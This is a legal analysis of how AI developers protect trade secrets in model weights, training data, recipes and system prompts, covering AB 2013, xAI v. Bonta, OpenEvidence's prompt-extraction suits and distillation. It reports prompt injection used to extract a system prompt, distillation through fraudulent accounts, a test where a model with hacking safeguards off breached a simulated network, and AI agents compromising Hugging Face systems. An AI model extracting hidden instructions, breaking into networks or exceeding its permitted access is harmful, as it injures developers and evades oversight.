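Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which then store the weights in their data centers. A deployment partner sells access to the model through its own service and may run its own copies. A developer does not forfeit the secret through either arrangement if the host or partner must keep it confidential, as Rockwell's vendors had to.

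A developer should avoid an arrangement like the one in Turret Labs, which let Lufthansa decide who could use the program but, as far as the complaint showed, bound no one to secrecy. The developer's contract should bind the host or partner to confidentiality, limit which of its staff can access the weights, and require it to log access and to delete its copies when the relationship ends. Writing these duties down also helps under the DTSA, which refers to measures the owner has taken, because a developer can more easily count a host's security measures as its own if the contract requires them.

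The developer can also encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that the host cannot read the file it stores. Running the model requires decrypting the weights, but some chips can do this in a protected area that the host's administrators cannot open. If such chips become cheap, a court may follow Judge Hand's reasoning about tugboat radios and expect developers to use them even if most of the industry does not.

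Customers who run a model on their own machines hold its weights and can generally reverse engineer them lawfully unless a contract forbids it. C3.ai, a business-software company, accused its customer Cummins of reverse engineering AI software supplied under a subscription agreement. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim in August 2024, according to *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* (Gatto, 2026). The judge decided only that C3.ai's allegations were plausible, but a developer that hands over weights without a contractual ban on reverse engineering would have a harder argument to make. Customers who only query a model never receive its weights, though they may learn something about them from the answers.

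### Public data and private choices

A developer cannot claim a public web page as a trade secret, but it may be able to claim its selection of pages. In United States v. Nosal (2016), a criminal case about an executive-search firm's database, the Ninth Circuit held that a collection assembled partly or wholly from public sources can be a trade secret. Gatto quotes the court's reasoning that what matters is "the secrecy of the claimed trade secret as a whole". The same rule fits Compulife's database, because anyone could get a single insurance quote from the company's website but not the database that produced the quotes.

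*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which xAI filed in its challenge to California's training-data law, gives an example of choices that might qualify as trade secrets. A developer that wants a model to learn law can collect opinions from court websites, as many rivals do. It might add less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, or assemble a private collection of briefs on common legal questions. Engineers then remove duplicate and incomplete entries. xAI argued that competitors who learned of a source they lacked would immediately try to get it.

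If xAI is right about that, the list of sources can be more sensitive than the data. A thief needs time and storage to copy a huge collection but could photograph a one-page list, and a rival with enough money could use that list to rebuild much of the collection. The developer should therefore restrict access to the list separately. For example, an engineer writing a program to remove duplicates needs samples of the data but not the full list of sources.

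A publisher that licenses its archive to one laboratory can usually license it to another, so the laboratory cannot claim the archive as its own secret. The metals distributor in Double Eagle lost for the same reason, because its customers could give the same drawings to anyone else. If the publisher promised not to reveal the deal, however, the laboratory could claim its choice of the archive and its method of filtering it as secrets.

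Labeling workers rate a model's answers, mark errors and write better answers for it to learn from. Developers often hire outside companies for this, and those companies may use large numbers of temporary workers who also take jobs for rival developers. A worker who handles 2,000 of one million examples sees 0.2% of them, far too few to reconstruct the collection. But every worker on a task has to read its instructions, which explain what the developer considers a good answer, so the instructions need more protection than any one batch of examples. The developer can give each group only the instructions for its own task and end access when the task ends.

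A confidentiality agreement with the labeling company does not fully protect the developer if the workers have not promised confidentiality themselves. Farmers Edge and nClosures both lost partly because of similar gaps. The developer should require the labeling company to get a promise from each worker, and should sometimes check that it has. No court has applied these cases to labeling work, but collecting an electronic signature with the other hiring paperwork is so cheap that a developer could hardly call it unreasonable.

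### What California makes developers publish

California requires AI developers to publish some facts about the data choices they try to keep secret. Its Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency law, usually called AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it, even if it released the system as early as 2022. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, any purchases or licenses, and any cleaning. It exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defense.

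The law has no exception for trade secrets. But it does not require developers to disclose weights, system architecture or the full contents of their datasets, as Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, points out. How much it requires them to disclose about their data depends on how high a level a "high-level summary" may take. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes a very high one:

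| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens, the small units into which developers divide data |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
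| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 and continues; first use was in 2021 |

A competitor could have guessed nearly all of this. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure is more structured and explains more, but neither company identifies a specific dataset.

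### Why xAI's claim of secrecy failed

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary of its own the next day. It argued that fuller disclosure would destroy its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto that this protection extends to trade secrets. To use the argument, xAI first had to show that it had trade secrets the law would make it reveal.

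xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. It said that all its employees agree to confidentiality, that it stores datasets in locations known only to those who need them, and that access depends on an employee's role and ends when a project no longer requires it. It also said that it uses security alerts and runs simulated breaches. Several owners won older cases with less protection, including Surgidev, which locked its files, and K-2, which had a remote factory.

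On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused to block the law while the case continued. He acknowledged that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*), but held that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented a ruling in its favor.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI argued that the differences matter to competition, but it did not allege that any of its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than those of its rivals, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The legal-data example in xAI's motion has the same weakness, because it describes what a developer might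 do rather than what xAI did.

Better security could not have fixed this problem. A judge who does not know what a company is guarding cannot decide whether competitors already know it, or whether the security measures suit the secret's value. NEXT Payment Solutions lost for a similar reason when it described what its software did but not how it worked. A developer can avoid this mistake without making its secret public by asking the court to let it file the details under seal. It might name one data source that its rivals do not use, or describe one filtering rule and the tests that showed its value.

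xAI also pointed to protective orders in other lawsuits, such as Tremblay v. OpenAI, that restrict who may see AI training data. It said that courts had thereby recognized trade-secret rights in such information. This is weak evidence. Judges often approve protective orders so that the two sides can exchange documents, without deciding that any particular document is a trade secret.

Before the ruling, Hattingh (2026) had identified a deeper problem with the claim in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. Even a well-described trade secret would not help xAI if AB 2013 did not require the company to disclose it. For example, if xAI has invented a better rule for filtering data, it can publish the fact that it filters its data without revealing the rule. It can also keep secret how it divides datasets between the main training and later refinement, because AB 2013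 does not ask for that.

Hattingh's distinction works well for cleaning methods but less well for sources, because the name of a little-known source may be the whole secret, and the law expressly covers "the sources or owners of the datasets". xAI loses nothing if California accepts "data from partners" as an answer, but it has a much stronger claim if the state insists on names.

Loring argues that xAI must explain why it cannot comply when OpenAI and Anthropic have done so without apparent difficulty. That comparison helps California only if the two companies' summaries satisfy the law, and no court has decided whether they do. LawAI, the research institute that published Hattingh's analysis, noted in a commentary that the attorney general had not yet issued guidance on how much detail a summary needs.

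### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17, 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide by an advocacy group that supports California. The judges heard argument on November 18 but had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Bernal has paused the case in his court until they rule, and developers must still post their summaries in the meantime.

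The appeal concerns only temporary relief. Besides its trade-secret claim, xAI argues that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on speech, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win. California's lawyers argue that xAI still has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

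*xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) reports that xAI likens its information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while California's supporters say the law requires only an ingredient label. Coca-Cola prints an ingredient list on every can and still keeps its formula secret. The comparison therefore helps California, provided that the state accepts entries as general as the "natural flavors" on the can.

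Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides, a developer gives up secrecy in anything it posts, including details the law did not require. The people responsible for keeping its data choices secret should therefore check the summary before it is published and compare it with what the company tells courts. A defendant accused of stealing a "unique" data mix will quote any public statement that makes the mix sound ordinary.

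### Researchers carry the recipe with them

A training recipe includes many small decisions. Gatto's examples of possible trade secrets include the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), the batch size, the reinforcement learning methods and the choice of fine-tuning data. A developer can restrict access to the documents and code that record these decisions, but the researchers who ran the experiments will remember many of them.

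Taking a secret by memory can still be misappropriation. In Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker (1999), the Washington Supreme Court refused to distinguish between client information that former employees had memorized and information they had written down. But taking by memory is hard to prove. Computer logs exposed Ding and Levandowski, but no log records what a researcher remembers, and a rival then uses the recipe inside its own data center, out of the owner's sight. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes proof of use as one of the hardest questions in such cases.

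Confidentiality agreements therefore matter more for recipes than for weights, because they cover conversations as well as files. xAI emphasizes in its agreements that every part of the development process is proprietary. That wording covers the recipe but does not help a researcher tell a valuable setting from routine practice, a gap that also hurt Electro-Craft's case. A better agreement would name types of know-how, such as data proportions and the results of failed runs, and managers would point out the most sensitive examples to the people working on them.

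Internal compartments limit how many people can leave with the whole recipe. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and 15% of them leave each year. If everyone knows the full recipe, 75 people leave with it annually, compared with about six if only 40 people know it. But if the other 460 each lose two weeks a year repeating experiments whose results they were not allowed to see, the laboratory loses nearly 18 years of work annually, as well as ideas that would have come from conversations between teams.

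Posner's test would count those losses, so it is unlikely to require a laboratory to isolate every project. It could well require the laboratory to share the final data mix and settings only with the team that runs the main training, because most other researchers can work without them. The broader results of experiments are harder to restrict, because what makes them valuable to a rival also makes them useful to colleagues.

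A company can also lose a trade secret by publishing it. Researchers want to publish papers, and companies release technical reports to attract customers and staff. Patent applications also disclose secrets, because the US patent office usually publishes them within 18 months of filing, as Gatto notes. Once a company has published a training setting, no confidentiality agreement can make it secret again. A reviewer who knows the recipe can check a draft in a few hours, which is little time compared with the research behind it. The reviewer might keep a statement that training had three stages but remove the proportions of data in each.

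The reviewer should also consider earlier publications. A paper may disclose the data mix, a conference talk may disclose the order of the training stages, and a job advertisement may disclose the type of reinforcement learning. Under Nosal, a combination can remain secret even when its parts are public, but that argument is weaker if a competitor could easily find the parts and work out how to combine them.

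Publication review cannot stop others from making the same discovery. If a university group publishes a training method that a laboratory had kept secret, the laboratory loses trade-secret protection for that method through no fault of its own. The value of a recipe may therefore depend on a short head start, which affects how much a laboratory should spend to protect it.

### What may a departing researcher use?

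California, where many AI companies are based, voids nearly all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. In some states, an employer can ask a court to block a move because the employee would inevitably use the employer's secrets in the new job. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted* explains that California's Court of Appeal rejected that approach in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002) because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete clause. The DTSA also bars injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions an injunction places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

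A laboratory therefore cannot keep a researcher away from rivals for a year while the recipe goes out of date. It also cannot infer theft from a group of departures alone. In its unsuccessful first complaint against OpenAI, xAI pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, Bloomberg Government reports. Because the law protects the move, the laboratory has to rely on measures it took before the researcher resigned.

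Employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, even if they acquired them at the old employer's expense. For example, any competent researcher knows that removing duplicate pages improves training data. A court would probably also treat a researcher's sense of why training runs become unstable as general skill. But a researcher goes beyond general skill by telling a new employer that the old one raised the share of computer code from 12% to 19% in the last stage of training because forty test runs showed that this worked best. Judge Alsup drew a similar line for sensor designs in Waymo v. Uber.

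Failed experiments are the hardest case. Negative results can be trade secrets, but a researcher who knows that a method fails cannot sincerely recommend it to a new employer, and no sensible court would order that employer to spend a month of computing time testing it. A laboratory has a stronger claim if the researcher passes on a detailed table of failed settings than if the researcher only advises against the method.

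The distinction between skill and secret is also a reason to keep good records. A dated log of the forty test runs would show that the laboratory discovered the 19% figure and that it was not obvious. A list of who saw the results would show whether the departing researcher did.

### What should a lab be able to show?

A laboratory that sues will need evidence of precautions it took before the loss, because later ones do not show that it guarded the secret at the time. In the table, only the requirement to describe the data secret in specific terms comes from a ruling on AI training data, and Bernal made that ruling at an early stage of a case that is now on appeal. The rest is inferred from older cases or from cases about other kinds of technology.

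| Asset | Evidence to have ready | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A current list of copies and of everyone who can export one | Inferred from Rockwell and Surgidev |
| Weights | Its reasons for rejecting costly measures such as isolation | Inferred from Rockwell |
| Weights | Confidentiality and access terms with each host and partner | Inferred from Turret Labs |
| Training data | A specific description of the selection or cleaning method, for filing under seal | X.AI v. Bonta |
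| Training data | Confidentiality promises that reach individual labeling workers | Inferred from Farmers Edge and nClosures |
| Recipe | Agreements and training that identify the secret know-how | Inferred from Electro-Craft and Wyeth |
| Recipe | Dated experiment records, with a list of who saw the results | Inferred from Waymo |
| Recipe | Records of publication reviews | Inferred from rulings on secrets disclosed in patents |

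Putting the reasons for rejecting a measure in writing carries some risk. If the developer in the worked example had estimated that keeping fewer copies would save $10 million and cost $3 million, and then done nothing, the defendant's lawyers would show that estimate to the jury. A developer that records such estimates should be prepared to act on them.

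## Can a model's contents stay secret when anyone can query it?

People who query a model on the developer's servers never receive its weights, but a competitor may learn a good deal by studying its answers.

Ordinary software raises the same problem. NEXT Payment Solutions could not claim its program's functions as secrets because every user could see them. Gershenson and Pope, in the Massachusetts chapter of the guide by Nathan and colleagues, write that courts usually give visible features far less protection than the hidden architecture behind them. Visible and hidden are harder to separate in an AI model, because users can sometimes get hidden material just by asking for it.

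One example is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Users normally don't see it, but the model processes it together with their questions. A cleverly worded request, which lawyers call a prompt injection, can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

A competitor may instead want the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. The new model has its own weights but behaves much like the original. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is legally disputed.

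### OpenEvidence and its hidden instructions

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence claimed its system prompt as a trade secret and alleged that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, had tried to get the chatbot's "full prompt with exemplars", partly by adding requests for it to ordinary medical questions.

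Lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told the reporter she had been expecting such a case but that nobody yet knew how hard these secrets would be to reverse engineer.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) said the company had obtained nothing. The main allegations concerned one 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot had replied with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." Pathway argued that the DTSA makes a company liable for acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, but not for an unsuccessful attempt to get one. It added that OpenEvidence had never described the prompt's contents, even under seal, and that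 the public could have typed the same questions without an account.

Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. This is a weak argument, because one company's published prompts do not reveal what another company wrote. The missing description was a more serious problem, and xAI later failed in California for a similar reason.

The argument about public access depends on how the chatbot responds when people ask for its prompt. If it refuses almost everyone, the prompt is not readily ascertainable, even though anyone may try to get it. If a competent person can extract the prompt in an afternoon, it resembles the camera that an engineer could copy in several days. Troutman Pepper Locke asked whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. They probably cannot if the model gives them to most people who ask.

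A defendant can acquire the prompt only if the developer's safeguards fail, and will then argue that the failure shows the prompt was never secret. The Eighth Circuit's ruling in AvidAir helps the developer answer this argument, because it held that a successful theft does not prove the owner's measures were inadequate. Records of failed attempts would also help, by showing that the safeguards usually held.

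No judge ruled on any of this. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence had sued in June 2025, bought Pathway that summer. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

The defendants in the Doximity case also argued that any member of the public could have asked the chatbot for its prompt. According to the law firm Steptoe, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims. It kept its breach-of-contract claim, which survived a further motion to dismiss. The defendants admitted that they had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt' to be submitted". *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on October 20, 2026 that the companies had settled. Whether prompt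 injection is an improper means of acquiring a secret therefore remains undecided.

### A robot on a public website

The closest appellate case is Compulife v. Newman, a dispute over a life-insurance database. The defendants' program collected more than 43 million quotes from Compulife's public website in four days, about 125 a second.

The first trial judge thought taking quotes from a public website could not be improper. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit disagreed and told the trial court to reconsider. As Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) explains, the court thought collecting quotes by hand would generally be proper, but automated collection of large parts of the database might not be. Compulife had given the public "implicit permission to access as many quotes as is humanly possible", but a robot could take far more.

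After a second trial, a new judge awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the award in 2024. The defendants had stressed that Compulife put no limit on how many quotes a visitor could request. The court answered that the whole compilation could still be a secret, because a person could hardly have gathered it from the website by hand. Compulife did not have to show what share of the database the defendants had taken, only that they had taken enough to pose a competitive threat.

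The decision is weaker authority on Compulife's own precautions. In 2020 the appeals court held only that the first judge had not clearly erred in finding a trade secret, and in 2024 it treated that point as settled because the new evidence did not undermine it. A different trial judge could have found it unreasonable to have no limit, and the appeals court might have upheld that finding too.

Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) compares the Compulife case with hiQ v. LinkedIn, in which the Ninth Circuit saw serious questions about whether collecting public LinkedIn profiles broke the federal computer-hacking law. The two decisions are compatible because liability for hacking depends on whether someone had authority to enter a computer system, while Compulife's claim depended on the secrecy of a collection that nobody could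 see as a whole.

### Is distillation spying or reverse engineering?

AI developers have accused competitors of collecting answers on a similar scale. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* recounts Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Elon Musk also admitted, while testifying in Musk v. Altman in 2026, that the American company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

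The competitor's best argument is that distillation is reverse engineering of a product on the open market, which the DTSA allows. A distiller that pays for access and queries the model never obtains the weights. It learns how the product behaves, which the developer shows to every customer.

Developers can reply that they chose to sell answers and keep everything else secret. The Eleventh Circuit helped their case when it compared the scrapers in Compulife to the photographers in duPont. Like a scraper, a distiller collects far more than any person could read, and it usually breaches the developer's terms of use in doing so. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend Compulife to distillation.

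That extension is difficult because a model's answers differ from Compulife's quotes. Compulife's database existed before anyone asked for a quote, and a competitor with enough quotes had, in effect, a large part of it. A model generates its answers on request, to questions the distiller chose. Sixteen million of those answers are not part of the weights, and normally not part of the training data either. The developer would have to claim something less tangible, such as the "aggregate of learned representations" in an analysis that Beck Reed Riden quotes, and describe it precisely enough for a judge to compare it with what the industry already knew.

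The Eleventh Circuit's point about human limits also applies poorly to AI services. Compulife built its website for people looking for insurance, whereas AI developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests automatically. Developers often charge by volume, and a program that sends a million requests is using the service as they intended, so volume alone cannot make the conduct improper.

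Both American statutes list misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so the developer has a stronger case against someone who opened thousands of accounts under false names than against a paying customer who gave its real name. The developer must still show that the person obtained a trade secret through the false accounts.

A developer might have a stronger claim over something specific that it withholds from users. For example, some models work through a problem in written steps, and the developer may show users only a summary. If a competitor tricked the model into revealing the full steps, the developer could point to text that it had kept hidden. That claim would resemble the one OpenEvidence dropped, except that the developer would have evidence that the competitor had obtained something.

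A smaller case shows that distillation can involve far less collection than Compulife did. OpenEvidence accused a third competitor, Veracity Health, of using "over 600 carefully-tailored questions" to build an imitation of its product. At two minutes a question, one person could type 600 questions in 20 hours, so OpenEvidence could not have argued that collecting the answers by hand was impossible. It did not bring a trade-secret claim, and Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone can observe a model's answers. The companies told the court at the end of October 2025 that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

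Industry custom could also affect the outcome, since duPont relied on standards of commercial morality. Pathway said that companies in its field commonly test each other's products, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid credentials to try Pathway's. Musk called it "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation means checking one model's answers against another's, which differs from training on them, but the two can look alike from the outside because both involve sending many structured questions and saving the answers. A developer may therefore be able to prove that a competitor collected its model's answers, but not what the competitor did with them.

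When Beck Reed Riden wrote about Musk's testimony, no published decision had directly addressed distillation. OpenEvidence's three lawsuits involved closely related facts, but all ended without a ruling on trade secrets.

### Do terms of use create a duty of confidence?

Terms of use bind only people who have agreed to them. Pathway argued that visitors could use OpenEvidence's website without being asked to accept its terms, and that Massachusetts law does not enforce terms presented that way. A developer can avoid this argument by making every user click to accept the terms before asking their first question.

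Accepting the terms still does not usually create a duty of confidence. Developers typically forbid customers to reverse engineer the model or to train competing models on its answers. OpenAI, for example, prohibits using its output to develop "imitation frontier AI models". The DTSA treats breach of "a duty to maintain secrecy" as improper. A customer who breaks OpenAI's rule has misused the service, but the rule did not require the customer to keep the answers secret. Anyone may post a chatbot's answers online, and many people do.

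A developer could add a promise of secrecy to its terms, but applying it to every answer would make little sense because people use chatbots to write emails, reports and advertisements they intend to share. A narrower, more credible clause could require users not to disclose or use any hidden instructions or internal reasoning that the system reveals by mistake. It would be easy to add and would supply the kind of promise that Turret Labs lacked.

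A ban on reverse engineering may also help by preventing the defendant from arguing that reverse engineering was a lawful way to get the information. The Texas statute and the early ruling for C3.ai both lend some support to this view. But courts should be cautious about treating every breach of such a ban as theft of a trade secret. Otherwise a company could remove the right to study its product by adding a sentence to its website. A breach is stronger evidence of theft when it comes with deception or a successful effort to extract something the developer had hidden.

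For most developers, a contract claim is simpler than a trade-secret claim because they do not have to prove that anything was secret, but it can be brought only against people who accepted the terms. Beck Reed Riden imagines a startup that builds a product on a freely available model, which somebody else had distilled in breach of a developer's terms. The startup never agreed to those terms, but under the DTSA it could still be liable if the model contained a trade secret and the startup knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Developers therefore have a reason to want trade-secret protection even when their contracts are good.

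### Which technical limits are worth having?

Rate limits, which cap how much each account can ask, are cheap but easy to evade. Anthropic's figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. A programmer could reasonably exceed that, so a cap low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also block honest customers. Under Posner's comparison of costs and benefits, a developer could reject such a strict cap. It would have more trouble defending a failure to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, because looking for them can expose a large campaign without restricting ordinary use.

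Account checks protect a model's contents only if they cover every way to query the model. OpenEvidence asked American healthcare workers for their National Provider Identifier, a number issued to US healthcare providers. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, did not have one and allegedly entered an invalid number. Checking the number would have taken little effort. But if Pathway was right that he could have asked the chatbot the same questions without an account, a better check would not have protected the prompt.

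For system prompts, Steptoe recommends screening users' requests and the model's answers, and limiting repeated or nearly identical questions. It also advises developers to keep sensitive logic out of the parts of the system that users can reach. This measure is the most reliable where it is practical, because a model cannot repeat instructions it never received. For example, a developer could put a valuable method for ranking medical sources in separate software and give the model only the ranked results.

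Detection also creates an obligation to act. OpenEvidence blocked the accounts it linked to Pathway. If a developer discovers that a competitor is distilling its model and keeps selling that competitor access, it will find it hard to argue later that the competitor took the answers without permission.

These measures cannot hide what a model's ordinary answers reveal. Steptoe suggests patenting functions that anyone can observe, but in Recentive Analytics v. Fox (2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying familiar machine-learning steps to a new field is an unpatentable abstract idea. A developer may have to add technical detail to its application to overcome that objection, and Steptoe warns that the detail could expose what the developer wanted to keep secret.

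## Does the standard rise with the value of the secret and the skill of the thief?

Under Posner's comparison of costs and benefits, a developer should have to do more if its secret is very valuable or if it faces more capable thieves, because both raise the expected loss from theft. That argument is sound for the secret's value but only partly right for the thief's skill, because extra security would barely slow some highly capable thieves.

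### When the secret is worth more

The Stuttgart appeals court and China's Supreme People's Court explicitly list the secret's value as a factor, and a German labor court found one employer's measures too weak for the value it claimed for its secrets. American judges sometimes consider value indirectly. Winston & Strawn describes an Illinois federal ruling that dismissed a claim because the owner had done "nothing to differentiate its protective measures" for the secrets from those for its other information. A framework in the law review *IDEA* (2025) puts the secret's value first among its factors.

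On the Illinois court's reasoning, a laboratory that keeps its model weights behind the same login as its routine files would have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures, even if the login is a good one. Few companies can afford to guard everything as closely as their best secrets, so a company that treats all its files alike has usually underprotected the most valuable ones. The reasoning would be unfair, though, to a company with excellent security everywhere. Rockwell, for example, kept all its engineering drawings in one vault.

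### When the thief is better

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret is worth $500 million and that its owner could spend $2 million a year on fixing known software flaws within hours instead of weeks. Whether it must do so depends on who is likely to attack:

| Likely attacker | Yearly theft risk without fast fixes | Risk with them | Loss prevented per year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
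| A few hackers looking for known flaws | 0.2% | 0.1% | $0.5 million | No |
| Many hackers using AI to look for known flaws | 2% | 0.5% | $7.5 million | Yes |
| A spy agency using flaws nobody else knows | 2% | 1.9% | $0.5 million | No |

The spy agency and the AI-assisted hackers pose the same risk of theft, but fast fixes stop most of the hackers and hardly any of the spies. A more dangerous thief therefore raises the standard only if some affordable measure would work against that thief. The threat from the spy agency might justify a different measure, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave the building, if it prevented enough theft to cover its cost.

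### The warnings of autumn 2026

duPont excused owners from guarding against the "unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable", and official warnings now make all three excuses harder to use for ordinary AI-assisted intrusions. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents probe a network automatically. As Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports, the agency said the tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

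The FBI followed on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Under an executive order, "super intelligence" is the federal government's term for AI, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI said the attackers had been active since at least October and were chaining small configuration mistakes to gain control of systems. It advised organizations to replace permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones and to revoke stolen credentials automatically.

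Such a notice does not change the law, but a defendant's lawyer could show it to a jury. An owner who left a permanent password exposed in January 2027 could hardly say that nobody had warned of the danger. Rowe (2008) wants owners to assess known technological risks of this kind deliberately. *Governance and Management of Trade Secrets*, a 2023 guide from The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, likewise recommends that companies choose their measures based on an internal assessment.

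An old risk assessment may not help an owner much. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A court should still judge owners by what they could have known before the theft, so these warnings have little bearing on a laboratory that lost its secrets in 2024.

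The NCSC was responding to a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute built a simulated network for a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research, with many recommended defenses and no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, broke through the defenses in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168.

This result could give an owner only limited support for arguing that even a well-run company cannot prevent such an attack, because the simulated company had nobody watching the network or responding to alarms. The models also started with more internal access than the institute intended. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. The result makes monitoring more important relative to measures to keep intruders out, since the agency thought such attacks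 would probably be detectable.

The intruder may be an AI agent that nobody told to steal. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* discusses an incident in which AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nealon considers court guidance on liability uncertain and advises companies to examine what their agents are allowed to do.

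Neither an agent like that nor a foreign hacker has signed an NDA. Courts decided most of the older cases on confidentiality promises because most defendants were employees or business partners. If more cases involve strangers and their software, the older ones will be a poorer guide, and courts will have to examine technical security more closely. Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026) similarly suggests that courts may come to want more than "ordinary NDA-and-password hygiene" from companies whose models the public can query.

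### Why it does not rise without limit

Courts do not require an owner to prevent every theft, as the rulings in AvidAir and Rockwell show. If thieves improve faster than affordable defenses do, owners will suffer more thefts even when they take reasonable measures.

Judges in accident cases also rarely mention the cost-benefit test, and it almost never explains their decisions, Wright argues in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*. Judge Learned Hand, after whom the test is named, mentioned it in only eleven opinions in five decades on the federal bench and, by Wright's account, applied it in none of them. Wright thinks courts look instead at the rights of the parties and the relationships between them.

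Wright was not writing about trade secrets, but the description also fits many of those cases, since judges have paid more attention to who promised what to whom than to how much the precautions cost. An owner's legal duty will therefore not double because a secret is worth $2 billion instead of $1 billion. Value is more likely to matter in coarse steps, when a judge or jury feels that the precautions were too weak for what was at stake.

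The Chambers article also warns of an "arms race" in which companies keep improving their defenses and have less to spend on creating anything worth protecting. Some of that spending could be a waste from society's point of view. If one laboratory's better security sends the thief to a competitor, the laboratory gains but the number of thefts stays the same. Once the competitor matches that security, both have spent more and neither is harder to rob than the other. But the article also argues that measures good enough to stop a stagecoach robbery would not be reasonable against digital piracy, and a standard that never changed would reward owners for ignoring new methods of theft.

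A rising standard could burden smaller developers most, because much of the cost of security does not shrink with the company. Suppose a monitoring team costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual risk of theft by one percentage point. It would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year for a developer with a $1 billion secret, but by only $1 million for one with a $100 million secret. The cost-benefit test would therefore require the team only of the first developer. WIPO's *Protecting trade secrets* interprets the EU test similarly, as requiring more of a large drug company than of a medium-sized business.

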